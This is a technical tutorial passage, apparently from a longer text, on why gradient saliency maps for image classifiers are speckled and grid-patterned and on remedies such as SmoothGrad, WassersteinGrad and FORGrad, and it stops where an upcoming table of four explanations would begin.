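The coin-flip assumption suits unrelated inputs, and it held on average in their networks with batch normalization. Without normalization, units responded more alike with depth, so 1/2ᴸ probably exaggerates the loss of correlation in those networks. It also exaggerates the loss for two nearly identical images, which matter most for speckle. If 99% of the units that are on for one image stay on for the other, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.99ᴸ in a plain network, which is 0.90 at 10 layers and 0.61 at 50. If 95% stay on, the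 correlations are 0.60 and 0.08.

### Gradients in trained classifiers

Training adjusts all the weights together, so the contributions of different paths no longer have to cancel. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training but left the question open. Separate evidence is therefore needed to determine whether shattering explains the speckle in a trained classifier's maps.

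In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gave an early example of fluctuating gradients in Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier. They computed gradients for images along a straight line from one photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to the human eye. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image. The example covers only one pixel in one photograph.

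Jiang and Chen (2026) report broader measurements in *The Scissors Effect*, a study of attacks that fool image classifiers. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at slightly perturbed copies, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.64 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.85 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in depth, but their images also differ in size and content, so depth may not explain the gap.

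A similarity of 0.64 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, which is far from white noise but still a large change for images that barely differ. For networks trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), the similarity was between 0.98 and 1.00, so stacking many ReLU layers does not inevitably make gradients unstable.

### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one image is erratic, an average over nearby images may be more informative. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

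M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh set of Gaussian noise values, one for each color of each pixel, with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values. They found that 10% to 20% usually gave clear maps that kept the object's structure, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference.

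In the earlier two-pixel network, the gradient jumped from (1, 3) to (2, 2) when b rose from 0.79 to 0.81 and the second ReLU switched off. In copies of the input with noise of σ = 0.1, that ReLU is on 53% of the time at b = 0.79 and 47% of the time at b = 0.81, so the average gradient moves only from (1.47, 2.53) to (1.53, 2.47).

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a different function, one whose value at x is the average score of all the noisy copies of x:

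S̄(x) = E[S(x + ε)], so ∇S̄(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

S̄ is S blurred over the space of possible images. It averages the scores of many noisy copies of a photograph and does not blur the photograph itself. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) connects this average to LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. With enough samples, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give the same explanation.

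Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. Adding noise to the images during training also cleaned up the maps, and combining it with SmoothGrad worked best. The researchers suggested that the sharpening might come from removing meaningless fluctuations, but that it might also arise because noise affects some textures more than others.

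Some speckle remains no matter how many noisy copies one averages over. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) show a VGG-16 map of a dog that stops changing after about 50 to 70 copies but is still speckled at 100. They attribute this to noise that pushes pixel values outside the range possible in a real photograph, for example by making a white pixel even brighter. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range.

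Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, σ, based on how far its value is from the nearest limit. On a scale from 0 to 1 and with their recommended setting, a mid-gray pixel at 0.5 gets a σ of 0.22, a bright one at 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure white one gets no noise. This keeps nearly all values in range but leaves very dark and very bright pixels with hardly any smoothing. Out-of-range values may not be the only cause, because the gradient of the blurred function can also vary from pixel to pixel.

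Sampling is also slow, since every noisy copy needs its own forward and backward pass. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the average derivative at each non-linear unit, which is more than 100 times faster. The result is probably an approximation, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

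Even a good estimate of the blurred gradient differs from the network's own gradient. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same photograph. The SmoothGrad maps agreed with each other much better than the plain gradient maps did, but they could differ considerably from the plain maps. Ye and Farnia prove an upper bound on this difference that grows in proportion to σ, and a bound on how much a map depends on single training images that shrinks as σ grows. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) calls the discrepancy between a network and its smoothed version an "explanation gap". Ye and Farnia suggest using little smoothing to find out why a particular network made a mistake, and more to find patterns that hold across networks.

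### Averaging squares and variances

Two variants of SmoothGrad use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance. The choice can reverse the ranking of two pixels:

| | Derivative in the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
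| Pixel B | 3 in half, −3 in the other half | 0 | 9 | 9 |

SmoothGrad ranks A first because B's derivatives cancel, while the other two rank B first. A mean square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared counts the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. Averaging absolute values has a similar effect, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. A researcher who wants the gradient of S̄ should average before dropping the signs.

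### How the noise level changes the map

The amount of noise also affects which features appear. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain this by breaking the network's output into waves. These waves run along a pixel's value, from dark to bright, and not across the image. In a high-frequency wave, the output rises and falls many times as one pixel brightens. In practice, fine detail across the image tended to produce high frequencies in this sense too.

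Suppose the score depends on a pixel value x between 0 and 1 as

S = sin(2πx) + 0.05 × sin(2π × 40x)

The second term is a ripple with one twentieth the height of the first and 40 times its frequency. Taking the derivative acts as a high-pass filter, because it multiplies each wave's height by 2π times its frequency. The slope of the main wave therefore reaches 6.3, while that of the ripple reaches 12.6. A gradient map would mostly reflect the ripple, even though it hardly affects the score.

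Averaging over noisy inputs acts as a low-pass filter. With Gaussian noise, it multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. With 1% noise, the ripple's slope falls from 12.6 to 0.5, while the main wave's slope stays at 6.3. With 20% noise, the ripple is gone, but the main wave's slope has also dropped, to 2.9. Taking the gradient and averaging over noise together form a band-pass filter, which gives the most weight to frequencies around 1/(2πσ). That is about 1.6 waves between black and white at 10% noise and 0.8 at 20%, so each noise level emphasizes a different part of the network's behavior.

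Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a similar filter for SmoothGrad-Squared, but the argument is less convincing there. Squaring removes the signs, so the rising and falling slopes of a ripple can't cancel. In the example, the ripple's average squared slope stays at about 79 for noise levels of 1% and above, compared with about 20 for the main wave at 20% noise. Their SmoothGrad-Squared maps for ResNet-50 do become smoother with more noise, so some other property of real networks may be responsible.

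However, their conclusion that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself does not depend on the filter. Suppose a score has a slope of 2 in pixel a, but only within 0.05 of the pixel's present value, and a slope of 1 in pixel b everywhere. With 2% noise, SmoothGrad-Squared assigns 3.95 to pixel a and 1 to pixel b. With 20% noise, pixel a falls outside that range in most of the noisy copies and has no effect there, so its value drops to 0.79 while pixel b's stays at 1. The ranking reverses even though the image and the network are the same. Ordinary SmoothGrad reverses too, from 1.98 against 1 to 0.39 against 1. Neither ranking is wrong, since one describes very small changes to the image and the other describes large ones. But someone who adjusts the noise until the map looks right could choose whichever ranking they expected.

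Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two alternatives to choosing the noise level by eye. One selects the level at which the filter best matches the frequencies in the network's output. The other, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared over a wide range of noise levels. On ImageNet, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.157 for SmoothGrad-Squared with the usual 10% noise, 0.187 with the selected level and 0.169 for SpectralLens. Both methods make the maps less arbitrary but scored slightly worse on this test. SpectralLens is also slower because it needs gradients at many noise levels.

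### Noise that moves attributions sideways

Averaging pixel by pixel assumes that noise makes the attribution at each position stronger or weaker but leaves it in place. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise also moves it. In a convolutional network, they describe two ways for this to happen:

- Noise can push a ReLU that was off above zero. This opens new paths, which lead to pixels that had no part in the original gradient.
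- Noise can make a neighboring position the largest in a max-pooling window, which moves the derivative there.

Suppose five noisy copies of an input each produce a map with one bright cell, in columns 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 respectively. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel gives a faint streak across five cells, each with a value of 0.2, which resembles none of the five maps.

WassersteinGrad averages the positions instead. It drops the signs in each map and scales the values to add up to 1, so the map can be treated as material spread over the grid. The distance between two maps is the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other, where effort grows with the square of how far the material moves. The average is the map with the smallest total distance to all the noisy maps, called their Wasserstein barycenter. In the example, this is a single bright cell in column 5, with some blur from a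 faster approximate calculation. WassersteinGrad takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad. A second version multiplies the barycenter by the original gradient, which restores the signs.

Essafouri and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that forecasts weather over France. They mapped which high-altitude winds influenced the rain it predicted around Paris. At noise levels below 40%, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the center of the attribution map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid cells. For a forecast five hours ahead, which runs the network five times in a row, the shift was about 115 km.

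Across 100 episodes of heavy rain, WassersteinGrad's one-hour maps were much more stable than SmoothGrad's, with a 21-fold improvement on one measure. The gain in faithfulness was small. For the five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762, compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad and 0.740 for VarGrad, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02.

They report no comparable result for photographs, where they accept that ordinary averaging works well. The weather network combines convolution with attention, which can also redirect gradients, so the measured shifts may not come from ReLUs and pooling alone. Averaging positions can also fail when the noisy maps highlight different parts of an object. If half of them highlighted only a dog's left eye and half only its right eye, the barycenter would fall between the eyes, while SmoothGrad would show both eyes at half strength.

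Neither average removes a pattern that appears at the same pixels in every noisy copy. For example, if a network's derivatives are always larger in every second column, the resulting stripes remain in the final map at any noise level. Methods such as FORGrad, which filters the finished map, target these patterns directly.

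## Grid patterns from strides and pooling, and ways to remove them

The grid patterns that remain after averaging over noisy copies of an image come from the network's architecture. A strided filter or pooling window covers the same positions in every image, so some pixels enter more calculations than their neighbors. Those pixels also receive more of the gradient in the backward pass.

### How a stride of 2 makes a checkerboard

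Take a single row of pixels and a filter of width 3 with weights (a, b, c). With a stride of 2, the responses are

h₀ = a x₀ + b x₁ + c x₂

h₁ = a x₂ + b x₃ + c x₄

h₂ = a x₄ + b x₅ + c x₆

and so on. Away from the ends of the row, each even pixel appears in two responses, once with weight c and once with weight a. Each odd pixel appears in only one, with weight b. If the class score has a derivative of 1 with respect to every response, the chain rule gives

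dS/dx = a + c at even pixels, and dS/dx = b at odd pixels

With all three weights equal to 1, the gradient along the row alternates 2, 1, 2, 1. With a stride of 1, it would be a + b + c = 3 at every pixel.

In two dimensions, the row and column patterns multiply. For a 3×3 filter of ones, rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others nearby.

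In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) attributed checkerboard patterns in generated images to the way neural networks enlarge a small map. Each cell in the small map adds values to a square of cells in a larger one, and the squares overlap unevenly whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. The backward pass through a strided convolution is the same operation, so gradients can show the same patterns. In one test, they trained an image generator using gradients from a second network. The generated images had a strong two-pixel pattern when the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, but a very mild one when that layer was ordinary.

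Training could in principle remove the imbalance by finding weights with a + c = b, such as (1, 2, 1). For a 3×3 filter, four sums would have to match: the four corners, the left and right middles, the top and bottom middles, and the center. Odena and colleagues found that image generators struggle to learn balanced weights. Networks whose squares overlap evenly also often learn filters that cause similar patterns.

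Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in which a 2×2 filter moves over a 16×16 image with a stride of 2. The filter's weights are all 1 except for a −1 at bottom right. The overlap is even because each pixel falls in exactly one window, but the gradient of the summed responses is −1 at the bottom-right pixel of every 2×2 block and 1 at the other three.

A 1×1 filter with a stride of 2 is the extreme case, because it skips three quarters of its input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters, which pass gradient back to only one position in four. In the most widely used versions of these networks, a 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 runs in parallel, so the other positions still get some gradient through the 3×3 filter.

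In a real network, the derivatives from the layer above are not all 1. If they vary independently around zero, contributions to the same pixel partly cancel. For the 3×3 filter of ones, the variance of the gradient then differs between pixels by up to a factor of 4, so its typical size differs by only up to a factor of 2. The grid appears as stronger and weaker speckle instead of a clean checkerboard.

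Each step that shrinks the maps can add a grid. In ResNet-50, the step from 14×14 to 7×7 can leave a pattern that repeats every two cells of the larger map, or every 32 image pixels, and the earlier steps can leave patterns that repeat every 16, 8, 4 and 2 pixels. Odena and colleagues found that such layers often compound each other's patterns in image generators, while layers with a stride of 1 dampen them. How much of the grid reaches the pixels therefore depends on the filters it passes through. In Herdt and colleagues' examples for ResNet-34, strong checkerboards covered the maps for hidden layers, but the maps for the input image were smooth.

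### Moving the image between calculations

Shifting the image changes which of its pixels the grid emphasizes. Odena and colleagues showed this with DeepDream, a program that repeatedly alters an image to strengthen a network's responses. When they applied the network at the same position at every step, the altered image had severe artifacts. Applying the network at a slightly different position each time, a technique called jitter, reduced the artifacts.

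The same idea works for the row of pixels above. We compute one gradient map for the original image and another for the image shifted by one pixel, then shift the second map back and average the two. Each pixel has been at an even position once and at an odd position once, so its average is (a + b + c)/2, which is 1.5 everywhere for a filter of ones. This assumes that the shift doesn't change the derivatives coming from the layer above, which is only roughly true in a real network.

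A two-dimensional image needs four shifts for one layer with a stride of 2. ResNet-50 shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so covering every combination of positions would take 32 × 32 = 1,024 shifts. A random sample of these shifts would probably remove most of the pattern, but each shift needs its own forward and backward pass.

### Changing the step that shrinks the map

Herdt and colleagues change the network's layers instead of moving the image. They wanted maps for hidden layers, where they hoped to find less noise than at the pixels and more detail than in the last feature maps. Checkerboards from strided convolutions made those maps hard to read, so the researchers tried three remedies:

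- **A changed backward pass.** At each strided convolution, take the gradient that the layer would normally pass down, shift it by one cell across, down and diagonally, and average the three shifted copies with the original. In the 2×2 example, this gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 everywhere. The network's predictions stay the same.
- **A changed forward pass.** Run each strided convolution on four shifted versions of its input and average the results. The backward pass then smooths the gradient automatically, but the predictions change.
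- **A surrogate.** Replace each strided convolution with a 3×3 convolution of stride 1, a bilinear reduction and another 3×3 convolution. Train these new parts to reproduce the output of the layer they replace, and keep the rest of the network fixed.

All three leave the first strided convolution unchanged, because computing the hidden-layer maps doesn't require gradients below it. The table shows the results. Total variation measures how much neighboring values differ, after rescaling the maps so that only their pattern affects the measure. The last three rows show changes from the original network, computed with DeepLIFT and averaged over several networks and layers.

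| | Original | Surrogate | Changed backward pass | Changed forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ResNet-34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| Accuracy, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
| Total variation | – | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | – | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | – | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

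The surrogate's accuracy is close to the original network's, and its maps are slightly better on insertion but clearly worse on deletion. The changed forward pass gives the smoothest maps, but it lowers ResNet-34's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so those maps describe a substantially different network.

That loss occurs because averaging over shifted inputs is the same as blurring the input before the strided convolution, and the network wasn't trained on blurred maps. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) proposes adding a smoothing layer with fixed weights to strided convolutions. A designer could do this before training, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network. The simplest smoothing layer averages two neighbors. It turns the filter (a, b, c) into (a, a + b, b + c, c)/2, so even and odd pixels both get (a + b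 + c)/2.

Herdt and colleagues suggest that the surrogate does worse on deletion because the original network relies on fewer pixels, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. However, the changed backward pass also made deletion worse, even though it leaves the network's forward calculation unchanged. Part of the uneven pattern may therefore reflect a real difference in how strongly the network reacts to neighboring positions. Alternatively, scattered maps may tend to score better on deletion.

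### Maps for hidden layers

The hidden-layer maps scored well compared with both usual choices, the input image and Grad-CAM on the last layer. Herdt and colleagues tested four classifiers on insertion and deletion, which makes eight comparisons. A hidden layer gave the best score in six of them. For the two standard ImageNet networks, the best scores were:

| Network | Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
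|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | DeepLIFT, best hidden layer | 0.679 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-34 | Grad-CAM | 0.648 | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepLIFT, best hidden layer | 0.706 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.147 |

These results somewhat overstate how well the hidden layers perform. The best insertion and deletion scores came from different layers, so no single map achieved both. The DeepLIFT scores are also the best of many combinations of layer and remedy, while Grad-CAM was tested in only one configuration. Plain gradients did worse, with a best insertion score of 0.531 on ResNet-50, far below Grad-CAM's.

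A hidden layer gave the best map in six comparisons. In four of them, that map came from the original network and still had the checkerboard, so removing the checkerboard was not the main reason for the high scores either. The surrogate gave the best map in the other two, both of which measured insertion. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose gradients are much more stable, the input image gave the best insertion score.

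The remedies were more useful for reading the maps. Herdt and colleagues examined a network that marks tumors in microscope images of tissue. The map for its last layer covered the whole tumor, which the network's output already showed. With the surrogate, the map for an early layer highlighted individual cell nuclei, and maps for later layers showed structures that the nuclei form. The researchers recommend trying the changed backward pass first, because it needs no training, and building a surrogate only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

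When we enlarge a hidden-layer map and lay it over the image, we assume that each cell still represents the part of the image underneath it. Smoothing the gradient does nothing to ensure this. The remedies also apply only to strided convolutions, not to max-pooling.

### Max-pooling and high frequencies

Max-pooling leaves gaps in the gradient because it passes each window's whole derivative to one position. With 2×2 windows and a stride of 2, three positions in four get nothing, whereas average pooling would give each of the four a quarter of the derivative. The position with the largest value varies from window to window, so the gaps are irregular. This is consistent with Odena and colleagues' belief that max-pooling caused the less organized patterns they saw beside the regular checkerboards in DeepDream images.

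Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect by splitting maps into waves. These waves run across the image, not along a pixel's value as in the discussion of SmoothGrad. A low-frequency wave changes slowly and might make one half of the image bright and the other dark, while the highest frequencies alternate from pixel to pixel. Muzellec and colleagues averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and over 1,000 images.

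Gradient maps and related methods had more high-frequency content than methods such as RISE, which alter the image and record how the score changes. Grad-CAM was in between. Methods with less high-frequency content also tended to have better faithfulness scores, which Muzellec and colleagues define as the insertion score minus the deletion score.

That comparison cannot show that the high frequencies are errors, because some of the smoother methods are smooth by construction. Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid, and occlusion hides a whole block of pixels at a time, so neither can produce pixel-scale detail. Smoothness also does not guarantee a high score, since occlusion scored 0.20 on ResNet-50, the same as gradient×input.

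Stronger evidence comes from following the gradient down through ResNet50V2, a later variant of ResNet-50. The gradient's share of high frequencies jumped at each step that shrinks the feature maps and stayed fairly stable in between. An untrained copy had a similar profile, so the architecture seems to cause the jumps rather than training. When the researchers used average pooling instead, the high frequencies became much weaker.

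Muzellec and colleagues attribute the jumps in high frequencies mainly to max-pooling. But in ResNet50V2 they replaced the strided convolutions along with the max-pooling layers, so this experiment does not separate the two causes. The VGG-16 results are clearer because all its convolutions have a stride of 1, so only max-pooling shrinks its maps. High frequencies also jumped at each of its pooling layers, while the trained convolutions in between smoothed the gradient. Average pooling reduced high frequencies.

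The researchers also varied the stride of VGG-16's pooling layers. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, and a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. So this content comes partly from selecting only the maximum in each window and partly from the spacing of the windows. With a stride of 1, neighboring windows overlap more, and a position that isn't the maximum in one window can be the maximum in another.

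Average pooling did not remove every artifact in ResNet50V2, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining ones come from strides. Average pooling is itself a strided filter with equal weights, so with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, it produces the same 4 to 1 ratio as the filter of ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the derivative itself also amplifies rapid changes in the score, so pooling is not the only source of high frequencies.

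### Does the fine pattern help predict the score?

If high frequencies in the gradient are only noise, removing them should not make the gradient worse at its basic task, which is to predict how the score changes when the image changes slightly:

S(x + ε) ≈ S(x) + ε · ∇S(x)

Muzellec and colleagues compared the error of this prediction before and after filtering. Even with only the lowest frequencies left, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. It was much larger when they set the gradient to zero, shuffled its values or replaced it with random noise. They got similar results on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. They conclude that the high frequencies carry little information.

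However, the result depends on which changes to the image one tests. Suppose the gradient along four pixels is (2, 1, 2, 1), and filtering turns it into 1.5 everywhere. If all four pixels become brighter by 0.1, both gradients predict a rise of 0.6. If the pixels change by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, the unfiltered gradient predicts a rise of 0.2 and the filtered one predicts no change. The filtered gradient can therefore predict the effect of broad changes well but miss the effect of fine ones entirely.

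### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes the high frequencies directly:

1. Compute the gradient for the image.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split it into waves, delete all waves above a cut-off σ, and transform the rest back.
3. Use the filtered gradient in the attribution method, for example by multiplying it by the image for gradient×input.

The cut-off is different for each combination of network and method. To find it, the researchers tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest faithfulness. They then tested the method on 1,280 other photographs. The results for ResNet-50 were:

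| Method | Faithfulness | With FORGrad | μFidelity | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient×input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 0.40 | – |
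| RISE | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | – |

The filter takes almost no time. A hundred filtered gradient maps took 0.89 seconds, compared with 5.24 seconds for Grad-CAM and 626 for RISE. Filtering improved SmoothGrad the most, which suggests that averaging over noisy copies and filtering across the image remove different things. Filtering did not improve SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

Filtering the gradient worked better than filtering the finished map, at least for some methods. SmoothGrad scored 0.37 with the gradient filtered and 0.32 with the map filtered. One likely reason is that the finished map no longer has the signs of the derivatives. If neighboring derivatives are +1 and −1, filtering them cancels them out, but without their signs both are 1, and filtering leaves them unchanged. The open-source library Xplique applies its version of the filter to the finished map, so its users may see smaller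 gains than the paper reports.

### How much detail the filter removes

The cut-off, σ, is easy to misread. Muzellec and colleagues give it in cycles per image, where 224 means no filtering. But a row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs a bright pixel and a dark one. DEEL's *FORGrad*, a page in Xplique's documentation, describes σ as a bandwidth between 0 and the width of the image, and recommends 15 for images 224 pixels wide.

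If the bandwidth counts positive and negative frequencies together, a σ of 15 keeps waves of up to about 7 cycles per image, so the shortest remaining wave is about 32 pixels long. The map then has at most 15 × 15 = 225 independent values, not many more than a 14×14 feature map. If σ counts cycles per image instead, the shortest remaining wave is about 15 pixels long. In both cases, the filter removes the finest grids, with periods of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, but a 32-pixel grid from ResNet-50's last reduction could remain.

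The filter also removes real detail at the same scale as the grid pattern. If a network recognizes a tiger cat by stripes a few pixels wide, the filtered gradient cannot show them separately. The gradient map has much the same weakness as an enlarged feature map, although its values still come from a gradient traced back to the pixels. Gradient×input and integrated gradients can still look sharp after filtering, but that sharpness comes from the photograph.

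### How far the scores support filtering

Muzellec and colleagues choose the cut-off that maximizes faithfulness, which is also the score that improves most. Tests on separate photographs show that the cut-off works beyond the images used to choose it, but leave open whether faithfulness is the right thing to measure.

μFidelity provides a partial check. It sets random groups of pixels to a fixed value and measures how well the drop in the class score correlates with the attributions of those pixels. FORGrad hardly changed it. Muzellec and colleagues explain this by a bias in μFidelity, which they tested with two kinds of random map. One had a smooth blob at a random place, and the other had the same values scattered over the image:

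| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scatter | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

The scattered map uses no information from the network, but its μFidelity is more than twice the blob's and about 80% of the gradient map's. The measure clearly favors high frequencies, so it could miss a real improvement from filtering, but this is not evidence that filtering helps.

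The same test is a reason to distrust the deletion score. Random scatter scored 0.138, close to the gradient map's 0.127, probably because removing scattered pixels damages the whole image at once. This could help explain why Herdt and colleagues' smoother maps did worse on deletion.

FORGrad's gains also come mostly from the insertion score. When Muzellec and colleagues repeated the tests with random noise in place of a constant color, filtering raised the gradient map's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. For integrated gradients, filtering raised faithfulness only from 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 in the original test. Filtering did not change which methods pass the model randomization test, which checks whether a map changes when the network's weights do.

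An outside test in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) found smaller gains. FORGrad raised the faithfulness of gradient maps from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. It is unclear which networks these figures describe. The comparison is labeled ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores equal the paper's averages over four networks. For ResNet-50 alone, the paper lists 0.396 for the unfiltered gradient map. If the filtered score of 0.308 comes from ResNet-50 alone, filtering lowered the gradient map's faithfulness.

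### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

The filter helps less on vision transformers. In Muzellec and colleagues' tests, the faithfulness of gradient maps rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, and that of integrated gradients from 0.19 to 0.21. SmoothGrad improved more, from 0.11 to 0.17. On ConvNeXt, gradient maps improved from −0.01 to 0.06, but integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small gains on transformers to smoother gradients and the absence of max-pooling and strides, but the claim about strides is not quite right. In ViT-B/16, the step that turns patches into tokens amounts to a filter 16 pixels wide with a stride of 16. Each pixel falls in exactly one patch, but its weights depend on its position there, as in the 2×2 example, so a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels is possible.

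*DAVE* (2026), designed for vision transformers, averages over small random changes to the input to suppress unstable high-frequency patterns, as SmoothGrad does. But it averages only the part of the gradient that follows the image consistently when the image is transformed. This is meant to exclude artifacts from the transformer's own operations, which SmoothGrad would include in its average.

### Choosing frequencies for each image

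FORGrad uses the same cut-off for all images, although a close-up of fur has much more fine detail than a plane against the sky. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the boundary between low and high frequencies to each image. Its method, FAMPE, extends AttEXplore instead of filtering the gradient. AttEXplore is an attribution method that moves the image step by step towards a different prediction and adds up gradients from randomly altered copies along the way.

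FAMPE splits the frequencies of each copy into two bands. The low band extends just far enough to hold 90% of the variation in the image. It adds separate random changes to the two bands and weights the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α. Raising α from 0 to 1 shifts the copy from only fine detail to only broad shapes.

The best α for insertion was 0.7 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, values that favor low frequencies. But it was 0.4 for Inception-v3 and only 0.1 for MaxViT-T, a network that combines convolution with attention. With these settings, FAMPE beat AttEXplore on four of the five networks and matched it on Inception-v3. The largest gain was on MaxViT-T, from 0.383 to 0.442.

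The result is evidence against assuming that no network relies on fine detail. It does not show that checkerboards are useful, because fine detail in an altered image is different from a high-frequency pattern in its gradient. A low-pass filter such as FORGrad can keep or remove high frequencies, but it cannot amplify them.

After the boundary was adapted to the image, the weighting of the bands still had to be chosen. On MaxViT-T, an image's best α was almost unrelated to the position of its boundary. Yavari and colleagues therefore added an optional step that tries 11 values of α on each image and keeps the one that scores best on a shortened insertion test. This raised the average insertion score over the five networks from 0.425 to 0.460 but required nearly three times as much computation.

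This step chooses α using a version of the score it is meant to improve, so Yavari and colleagues also checked whether the maps fell on the labeled objects. Across five networks and two measures of location, choosing α for each image improved the result in three of ten comparisons, worsened it in one and made no clear difference in six. Most of the gain in insertion therefore came without a matching improvement in locating the objects.

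## Whether the noise is an error or a true reading of the network

The speckle and grids in a gradient map are part of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which backpropagation computes exactly, apart from rounding. Anyone who calls them artifacts therefore needs a reason other than a calculation error.

### A correct derivative that misleads

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, describe a gradient map as showing how slight changes to single pixels would affect the network's output. Most people who look at the map want to know something else, such as which part of a cat the network recognizes. A pattern in the map is an artifact if it is correct as a derivative but misleads someone looking for that other information.

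In the row of pixels from the last section, the filter of ones gave even pixels a gradient of 2 and odd pixels a gradient of 1. These gradients describe the network correctly, since brightening x₄ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while brightening x₅ by 0.1 raises it by 0.1.

Suppose a cat's whisker is one pixel wide, with a brightness of 0.5 on a black background. It adds 1.0 to the score if it falls on x₄, but only 0.5 if the camera moves slightly and it falls on x₅. The network does depend more on x₄, but for reasons unrelated to whiskers. The average of the two pixels' gradients (2 and 1) is 1.5, which is wrong for both pixels but is a better measure of how strongly the network responds to whiskers.

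Which map is better therefore depends on its use. An attacker who can change only a few pixels needs the 2s and 1s. The deletion score is also computed by removing individual pixels, which may partly explain why Herdt and colleagues' surrogate did worse on it. A smoothed map is better for broad changes, whose effects Muzellec and colleagues' filtered gradients could still predict.

### Four explanations of the speckle

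We know what causes the grid and can work out which pixels it favors. The speckle is harder to explain. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, review three earlier explanations and add their own, which is the last in this table:

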